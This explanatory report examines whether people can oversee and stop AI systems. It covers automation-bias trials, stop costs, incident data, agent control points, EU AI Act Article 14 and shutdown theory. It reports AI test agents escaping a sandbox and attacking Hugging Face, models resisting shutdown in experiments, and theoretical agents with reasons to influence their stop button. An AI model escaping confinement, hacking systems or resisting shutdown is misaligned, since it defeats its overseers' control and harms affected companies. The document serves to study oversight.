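Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of weighing the evidence oneself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it leads people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to act on its incorrect advice. For example, a nurse might assume that the pump is working because no alarm has sounded, or accept a wrong dose because the software recommended it.

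Making a system more reliable can make its overseer less attentive. If a pump almost never fails, it is rational for a nurse to spend more time on other patients. After months without an incident, this can become what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

A randomised trial in Pakistan tested whether training protects doctors from bad AI advice. Between June and August 2025, 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered evaluating its output critically. For half of them, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and their preferred diagnosis was correct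 in 90.5% of cases. Doctors whose advice contained errors scored 73.3%, and their preferred diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

These doctors were free to ignore every recommendation, yet that freedom and their training were not enough to make their oversight effective. But because the trial had no group working without AI, the difference in scores reflects both the harm from wrong advice and the loss of correct advice in the same three cases. It does not show how well the doctors would have done alone.

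Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two trained doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small. The warning also depends on the other models detecting the error, which may be easier when a researcher has planted it than when all the models make the same mistake.

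In a larger experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. The participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. Using a fair AI reduced gender bias, but the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination.

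People can also trust AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public. Participants first made their own identification, then saw a recommendation that could contradict it. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. This may differ from the doctors' trial because these participants had already committed to an answer. Sterz and colleagues mention withholding the AI's output until people have formed their own view, so that it doesn't steer them. The West Point results suggest this could also make people dismiss good advice.

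In all these experiments, people receive advice and then decide. A nurse who watches a running pump has a different task, because the drug keeps flowing if the nurse does nothing. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how often overseers miss a fault that triggers no alarm.

### When stopping costs too much

Even people who notice an error may not correct it if correcting it is inconvenient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

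An emergency stop can require much more effort than correcting a label. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* argues that people avoid emergency stops because the interruption may be expensive and restarting the system takes time. Instead, they let the process run or find an unofficial workaround.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a fault will cause harm H with probability p, and that stopping the system costs C but reliably prevents the harm. Stopping is worthwhile if

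p × H > C

If a collision on a packing line would cost €100,000 and a full restart costs €20,000, a worker should stop the line only if the chance of a collision is above 20%. If the worker can instead pause the line briefly at a cost of €200, the threshold falls to 0.2%. The worker's own threshold may be higher in both cases if the company blames workers for lost production but does not reward them for preventing accidents.

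The paper proposes adding a temporary intervention, after which the system can easily resume. Its example is the brake assistant in trucks. When a car joins the motorway just ahead, the assistant may brake unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off and then forget to switch it on again. An intervention button would suspend the assistant for a preset time and signal when it was active again. If drivers pressed the button at every motorway entrance, the manufacturer would know that the assistant needed changing.

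Temporary interventions can also do more than pause a system. A driver could take over the steering until the car has passed a construction site, or lower the speed for one stretch of road. A warehouse manager could delay a single order until after a storm without changing how the software handles later orders.

The proposal rests on examples, and its author notes that no empirical studies have yet established what such interfaces require. Resuming automatically is also dangerous when the fault is still there. If a nurse paused a pump because its software had raised the dose too far, a timer that restarted the same software could cause a second overdose. A temporary pause suits a working system that has met an unusual situation, but if the system is faulty or compromised, the overseer still needs a full stop that lasts until someone has checked it.

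Making a system easier to stop does not ensure that anyone will stop it. The riders who passed Steven McCluskey at Davis station could have stopped the escalator by pressing a button, but did not.

### Can oversight rules legitimise flawed systems?

A rule that requires human oversight may create false confidence if overseers often miss errors and avoid stopping systems. Ben Green made this argument in a 2022 paper on human oversight of government algorithms, after examining 41 policy documents from around the world. As Sterz and colleagues summarise the criticism, there is little evidence that people and algorithms reliably make better decisions together than either would alone. People trust the system too much in some situations and too little in others, and neither training nor displaying the system's confidence consistently helps.

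Organisations often introduce AI because they expect it to make better decisions than people, yet they then rely on people to catch its mistakes.

Ineffective oversight can be used to justify a flawed system. For example, a public authority might buy software that wrongly flags many people for benefit fraud. When critics object, the authority replies that an official reviews every case. If the official approves nearly all the flags, the errors continue, but the authority has an answer to its critics. Green therefore called for institutional oversight, in which an authority would need evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before relying on them to do so.

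Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. In some studies, operators found errors in automated systems, and better design can improve cooperation between people and machines. One method has the software propose a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. The software decides if the set contains only one answer; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For some tasks, this produces more accurate decisions than letting the person choose from all possible answers. But if the only answer in the set is wrong, no person reviews it.

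Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, argues similarly to Green that authorities should test human oversight and should not rely on it where it fails to prevent harm or makes matters worse. A trial with nurses and planted pump faults would be such a test. Hiring has no easy equivalent because, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out, judging whether a decision is biased requires knowing the correct outcome.

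Green's criticism applies most clearly to rules that only require a company to assign an overseer. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective oversight, but this answers the criticism only if somebody checks whether the oversight works. The criticism is a reason to improve or abandon the fraud software instead of treating the human reviewer as a sufficient safeguard. It does not show that removing the reviewer would help, since the software would make the same errors without one.

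### What was missing in real incidents

Perez's study of the AI Incident Database offers evidence from real incidents on what prevents people from stopping harmful systems. Perez started with 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026 and set 80 aside to develop the coding rules. Two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the other 1,400 after reading a summary and up to eight reports for each. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

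The system was stopped in 241 of these incidents. Companies and other private organisations decided to stop it in 76 cases, public agencies in 58 and courts in 41. A platform or cloud provider cut the system off in another 34. A technical mechanism inside the system stopped it in only 32.

Nothing stopped the system in the other 972 incidents. In 340 of them, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but unavailable, either because nobody had the legal or institutional authority to carry it out or require it (506 cases) or because the technology did not yet exist (126). Perez did not class any incident as impossible to stop even in principle.

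COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, is an example of missing authority. Critics documented its inaccuracy and racial bias, but no institution was responsible for reviewing and suspending it, and the courts that heard challenges let its use continue. A security robot that ran into a small child at a California shopping mall in 2016 is an example of missing technology, because it could not detect the danger in time.

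The missing element varied with the type of harm and the system's autonomy. Perez classified systems as agentic if they pursued a goal over several steps and acted on the world with little supervision, so the category includes self-driving cars.

| Incidents in which a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share with authority missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
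| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The first four rows divide the 632 incidents by harm, and the last three divide the same incidents by autonomy. The 30 agentic systems without the necessary technology were 15 vehicles, 8 robots, 6 software agents and one other system. Eighteen of the physical harm cases involved chatbots and similar systems, and most of these were self-harm or harm from medical advice. Perez did not plan this breakdown in advance and describes it as exploratory.

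### How reliable are these figures?

The database contains reported harms and near misses, so a stop that prevented an accident without anyone reporting it is unlikely to appear there. Perez also did not count withdrawing a system after the harm was complete as a stop. For example, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident still counts as one without a stop. The 80% of incidents without a stop is therefore not an estimate of how often people fail to stop AI systems in general.

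The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of the incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez settled some disagreements personally and the rest by rules fixed beforehand. In 273 of the 972 incidents without a stop, the models disagreed on whether a stop was available but unused or possible but absent. An incident in which an operator could switch off the system but had no duty to do so could fit either description. Perez also checked 24 difficult cases on which the models agreed, and changed the coding in five.

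The split between authority and technology is the least certain result, because Perez has no figure for how often the models agreed on it. The split also depends heavily on one rule, under which the models classed deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as cases of missing authority. Perez's reason was that these cases mainly lacked a legal duty to remove the content and a way to enforce that duty across borders. But the coding rules also noted that no technology could reliably screen such content before publication, which would support classing these as cases of missing technology instead.

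Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases of missing authority. When Perez reclassified 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement between the models, the share with missing authority fell from 80% to between 68% and 77%. Reclassifying all 249 as missing technology would lower the share to 41% (257 of 632), and excluding them would lower it to 67% (257 of 383). The finding that authority was usually missing therefore depends on how one classifies deepfakes.

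### Does controllability come first?

Missing technology accounts for 126 (13%) of the 972 incidents in which the system was not stopped. Including the 249 disputed cases raises this to 375 (39%). Even then, in most of the incidents a means of stopping the system existed, but people did not use it or had no authority to do so, and better controls alone would not have solved those problems.

A system can lack necessary technology and still have a stop function. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry trailer that its cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky, and the driver died. Perez classes this as a technical gap because the car could not detect the hazard in time, but the driver could still have used the brakes.

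TS 8200 is still right that a person cannot intervene in a system that allows no intervention. For robots, vehicles and software agents, the first task is often to build the means of control. The evidence for this comes from only 35 agentic cases, however, and the models' answers agreed less often about autonomy than about what had stopped a system. For software such as COMPAS, the first task is to decide who may suspend its use. A judge can ignore a risk score without any change to the program, but only an institution with the necessary authority can stop every court from using it.

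## Can the requirements be met for AI agents?

An AI agent plans a task and carries it out through tools such as email, web browsers and payment accounts, with little human involvement. Under TS 8200, it is controllable if it shows a controller its state and carries out the controller's instructions. Engineers can meet both conditions for a drug pump because it is one device with a few states. An agent that organises a conference, however, might use several companies' services to write to 200 guests, reserve hotel rooms and pay a deposit.

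### Seeing what an agent is doing

The pump in the earlier example had five states and at most 25 transitions. Suppose the conference task has 20 steps, and each can be not started, under way, finished or failed. The task then has 4²⁰ states, or about a trillion. Developers can group these into a few meaningful ones, such as "preparing", "waiting for approval", "acting" and "stopped". But "acting" would cover both an agent that has sent one invitation and one that has sent 199, so the organiser also needs a log of what the agent has done.

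Agents can also start other agents to help them, and each one adds its own states. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that oversight becomes difficult when agents and subagents interact at superhuman speed and scale, particularly because people only partly understand how agents reach their decisions.

Some products show users the agent's reasoning, plan and actions step by step. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied the interfaces of 22 agent systems and identified this as one of six designs that regulators could require. They warn that it helps only if the displayed reasoning matches the process that produces the actions. The display also needs enough detail to reveal problems without overwhelming the user. Actions are easier to check than reasoning because they can leave records that don't depend on the agent's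 account, such as a sent email.

Even a complete log may not reveal a problem in time. According to Perez, agents in realistic tests often go wrong gradually, through a series of steps that each look sensible but end in a violation. He cites a monitor by Dhodapkar and Pishori that detected about 95% of such violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance. If each step takes two seconds, this gives about seven seconds' warning, less than half the time the nurse needed to reach the pump and understand the fault. The monitor would therefore have to pause the agent automatically and then ask a person what to do.

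Monitoring also costs money. TechSpot reports estimates that OpenAI's safeguards add about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

### Control points in many hands

A language model by itself only produces output. Perez explains that when a model requests that an email be sent, the email is sent only if the program that runs the model executes the request. This program is conventional software, so people can stop it by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. However, they may have to do this in several places, as the conference example shows.

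| Control point | Who can use it | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program running the agent | The organiser | New actions by the agent | Emails already scheduled with the email service |
| Access to the model | The model's provider | New output from that model | The program, if it can switch to another model |
| The password for the email account | The account's owner | New emails from that account | Hotel bookings and payments |
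| The cloud server | The cloud company | Everything on that server | Tasks on other servers |
| The hotel's booking site | The hotel | Bookings at that hotel | Bookings elsewhere |

In Perez's analysis, the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop only part of an agentic system. The organiser might end the program, but a scheduled reminder could still reach 200 guests the next morning. Stopping the agent cleanly means dealing with every scheduled task and every instruction already sent, which Perez compares to shutting down a chemical plant in the right order. The organiser can do this only with a list of everything the agent has started, so an agent that does not show its state is harder to stop.

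Designers must also decide whose instructions count. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. He also imagines the opposite problem, in which an agent lets a connected oven overheat and the only person present is a child without an account. One solution is the rule suggested earlier for the pump, under which anyone could press "hold" but only a nurse could restart it. An agent could accept a pause from anyone nearby but require the owner's login before it deletes files or transfers rights.

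A control can also affect more people than its user intends. To comply with the US order on foreign nationals, Anthropic had to withdraw two models from everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent the order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June 2026 and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

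The company could not control access precisely enough for the order. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an article by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, concludes that companies now need to consider whether they should have controls for establishing users' nationality. Such controls would let a company stop access more precisely, but it would have to collect sensitive information from a very large number of people in case a government ever gave such an order.

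### Stopping a half-finished task

Many agent products already let users intervene. Feng and colleagues distinguish interruption, in which the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the user does some of the work. With OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, and Orca, an experimental browsing system, the user can take over the environment the agent is working in. With Cocoa, a system for planning and carrying out tasks with an agent, the user can take over individual steps.

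Some products also have a "watch mode", which requires the user to supervise the agent directly on sensitive sites, such as banking sites. Feng and colleagues compare this to the rule that Tesla drivers must keep their hands on the wheel, because people can comply with either while thinking about something else.

These controls do not specify what should happen to an action already under way. Feng and colleagues ask whether the agent should abort at once, finish the current step or undo what it has done. Suppose the organiser notices a wrong date after the agent has sent 100 of the 200 invitations. Aborting prevents another 100 mistakes. Finishing the current step adds at most one mistake if the step is a single email, but 100 if it is the whole batch. The agent cannot undo the invitations already sent, because it cannot remove emails from other people's inboxes.

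Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that rollbacks will work for agents, because a rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, and there may be none after an irreversible action. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells its owner's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations, and reversing the trades is slow, costly and incomplete. In another, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Stopping the agent does not restart the plants, which need days to recover.

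TS 8200 defines a safe state by its consequences, so a stopped agent is not necessarily in one. Developers can make safe states more common by changing the order of the work. The conference agent could first write all invitations as drafts, reserve rooms that the organiser can cancel for free, and then wait for the organiser's approval. Stopping the agent before that approval leaves little to repair. Once the emails start going out, the best available state may be one in which no more are sent and the organiser has a list of the recipients. That state does not fully meet the definition if guests have already booked flights for the wrong date, but the organiser can use the list to warn them.

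This approach is harder to apply when the agent chooses its own steps, because the developer cannot arrange them in advance. The developer can still require approval in every task for certain types of action, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The program has to enforce this requirement, because an instruction given to the agent can be lost, as happened with Summer Yue's agent.

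### Who stopped OpenAI's agents?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Perez, there were about 1,200 agents, and 700 of them took part in the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
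|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees signs of unauthorised communication and internet access by agents |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and later resumes the tests |
| 9 to 13 July | Hugging Face's recovered records of the attack cover this period |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has detected and contained an attack |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
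| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack and that the company removed the intruder without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its systems before the two companies made contact. According to a later Hugging Face timeline, the agents had spent about two and a half days inside those systems.

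But Hugging Face could stop the agents only on its own systems. OpenAI could stop the agents themselves, but it did not yet know that they were responsible. Although Hugging Face's stop succeeded, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the agents turned to OpenAI's own internal networks from 13 to 19 July. Nearly eight weeks had passed since an OpenAI team first saw warning signs. The people who handled the incident on 5 July did not recognize the significance of these signs.

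The main problem at OpenAI was therefore inadequate monitoring. The company had software that checked models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Feng and colleagues noted in 2025 that many products show users that an agent is confined to an isolated environment, but few show whether the confinement still works.

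OpenAI has since set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, according to TechSpot. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI added that a central system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

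If each stage took the maximum time, the agents would stop after about 60 minutes and 35 seconds, and the halt would take only the last 35 seconds, or 1% of the delay. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the attackers over roughly four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. At that rate, the agents would take more than 160 actions in the hour before the halt and one or two during it. A faster halt would therefore barely help, just as a faster alarm barely helped the nurse. OpenAI aims to eventually shut down severe cases automatically, which would remove the time people need to decide.

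Stopping a model's output also does not undo what it has done elsewhere. Hugging Face still had to replace stolen passwords and rebuild the affected machines.

### Does Article 14 presuppose too much?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act, which lists what an overseer must be able to do, assumes a form of control that is hard to establish for agents. In their view, it assumes that people can understand an agent's behaviour in real time and that it is technically possible to stop the agent or reverse its actions. They add that a kill switch works only if someone can specify in advance which events should trigger it, and that agents often face situations nobody has foreseen.

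The July incident supports the first part of this argument, since OpenAI took weeks to recognise what its agents were doing. The point about kill switches is weaker because it applies only to automatic ones. Article 14 requires a stop function that a person can use, and a person can press a button for a reason nobody foresaw. But an agent that acts within seconds is too fast for this and needs an automatic stop, which brings back the problem of specifying the trigger.

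The overseer also needs these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the Act does not require every action to be reversible. If a hiring agent needs approval before it rejects anyone, a recruiter can disregard a proposed rejection before it takes effect, so there is nothing to reverse.

A defender of the Act could also reply that the difficulty is intentional, because it keeps high-risk agents off the market until someone can oversee them. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that even where oversight is possible, it can be expensive and undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work independently. A company may dislike these drawbacks, but they do not make the requirement impossible to meet.

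Gardhouse and colleagues' argument about information is harder to answer. A company that builds a hiring agent on another firm's model must enable overseers to detect failures and interpret outputs. To do so, it needs to know how the model behaves, but they find that the Act does not require the model's provider to disclose enough. They also doubt that the deployer's duty to follow the instructions for use includes setting up complex oversight arrangements. A company that deploys the agent could then receive good controls and instructions but lack the staff to use them.

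Article 14 therefore seems workable for agents that need a person's approval before they take irreversible actions. It is much harder to satisfy for agents that act quickly and irreversibly through other companies' services, and providers may have to restrict those agents before they can sell them for high-risk uses.

### Will an agent accept a stop?

A pump has no reason to prevent a nurse from pressing "hold", but an agent that pursues a goal might have one, because it usually cannot reach its goal once stopped. In controlled experiments, some advanced models have resisted shutdown. Theorists have tried to work out which kinds of agent would accept being stopped.

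*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models an agent that has the same goals as a person but is uncertain what those goals are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of gaining the person 10 points and a 40% chance of losing them 10. The person knows which is true and stops the agent if the action is harmful.

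| The agent's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is harmful (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Letting the person decide is best because the person's decision contains information the agent lacks. If the agent were certain that the action was good, it would gain nothing by deferring, because acting at once and deferring would both be worth 10 points.

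The result also depends on the person's judgement. If the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, whether the action is good or harmful, deferring is worth 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 1 = 5 points, which is still better than acting. But if the agent is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 points and deferring only 8.5. With these payoffs, deferring is better than acting only if the person's error rate is lower than the chance that the action is harmful. An agent that learns more about its task, or has a careless overseer, therefore has less reason to accept a stop.

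According to Perez, the computer scientist Stuart Russell concludes that only an agent that remains uncertain about its objective will reliably let people switch it off. The model also assumes that the agent aims to benefit the person. An agent that pursues a fixed score has no such reason to treat "stop" as useful information.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) studies the different problem of what an agent learns from being stopped repeatedly. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or do the more important job of fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person stops the robot outside and carries it in to protect it. If fetching earns 10 points and sorting earns 6, but rain interrupts half the fetching trips, then fetching earns only 5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors even on dry days.

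Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not distort what it learns in this way. They showed that this depends on the learning method. Q-learning, a common method, estimates each action's value by assuming that the agent will choose the best available actions afterwards, so in the long run a forced return indoors does not lower its estimate of the value of fetching. Sarsa, a similar method, learns from the actions that actually follow, including forced ones, so it must be modified to be safely interruptible. The result concerns learning from interruptions and does not guarantee that an agent that already understands its stop button will not interfere with it.

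In *The Shutdown Problem*, Elliott Thornley examines whether an agent can be designed to shut down when someone presses a button, not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise do its work well. He proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some conditions that seem modest will often try to influence the button, even when they have to give something up to do so.

A simple case shows why indifference is fragile. Suppose an agent can compare any two outcomes, ranks them consistently, and is designed to be indifferent between shutting down and staying on to process 100 orders. Because it prefers 101 orders to 100, it must prefer 101 orders to shutting down, which gives it a reason to keep the shutdown button from being pressed. If only 99 orders are available, it prefers to shut down and has a reason to get someone to press the button. It could stay indifferent in all these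 cases only if it didn't care how many orders it processed, which would make it useless. Thornley's theorems also show that patience conflicts with keeping an agent from influencing the button, because an agent that values the distant future may give up more now to influence it.

Designers could penalize an agent for resisting a stop command, but any finite penalty can be too small. If an agent loses 1,000 points for resisting, a task worth 1,001 outweighs the penalty. Alessio Benavoli and colleagues therefore conclude, in work that Perez discusses, that the stop command must take absolute priority over every other goal. Vincent Conitzer suggests the reverse, an agent whose main goal is to be switched off. While it is too weak to achieve this, it does useful work as a secondary goal. If it becomes able to defeat its restrictions, it uses that ability to shut itself down. This protects people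 only if developers then stop building stronger systems, which the design cannot ensure.

These results describe idealised agents, and today's language models do not necessarily have consistent preferences or calculate expected values. The results still give developers a reason to put control points where the agent cannot reach them. An agent's preference to keep running matters little if its owner can revoke its password, but the July incident shows that agents can get past barriers their developer had tested.

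### Is full control possible?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, however well they design it. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) distinguishes four types of control by how a self-driving car might respond to the command "Please stop the car!"

| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway |
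| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop |
| Delegated | Does not wait for a command and takes the passenger to the gym, because exercise would be good for them |

A passenger with explicit control of a self-driving car may give it a dangerous order. Under delegated control, the car may choose something better for the passenger, who is then no longer in control. Yampolskiy concludes that people can either keep control or hand it to a safe AI, but cannot have both control and safety. He focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and holds that partial safety is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake.

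The car example is less troubling for ordinary machines. The automatic stop in UN Regulation No. 157 is close to implicit control, because the passenger can no longer stop in the fast lane but still decides that the journey ends. Yampolskiy accepts that some control is possible in some situations, and that a simple program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable, so his argument allows for a controllable drug pump or conference agent. He is right that nobody has proved that superintelligence can be controlled, but the lack of a proof does not show that control is impossible.

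*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) rejects the idea that control is all or nothing. Its account is an answer to Yampolskiy's demand for full control, although it cites him only in passing. It defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. This requires the ability to change the goals; a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with disturbances; and subordinate goals that fit the main one.

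By this definition, control always belongs to a particular person or organisation at a particular level. On 16 July, Hugging Face had regained control of its platform, while OpenAI still lacked control of its agents. A conference organiser whose agent ignores a stop command has lost control of it, but may keep control of the conference by revoking the agent's password and writing to the guests personally. Chin and colleagues also stress that systems far less capable than a superintelligence can cause people to lose control, even if the AI gains none itself. For example, a court may be unable to work properly if people flood it with AI-generated evidence.

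Unlike Yampolskiy's standard, this account makes it possible to ask how much control is enough for a particular purpose. But it also means that people can be in control of what they care about even if they cannot intervene in the AI system at all. An organiser who can only repair the damage afterwards may satisfy Chin and colleagues' definition, but an agent that left its overseer in that position would fail Article 14(4)(e) if the agent were required to have a stop function.
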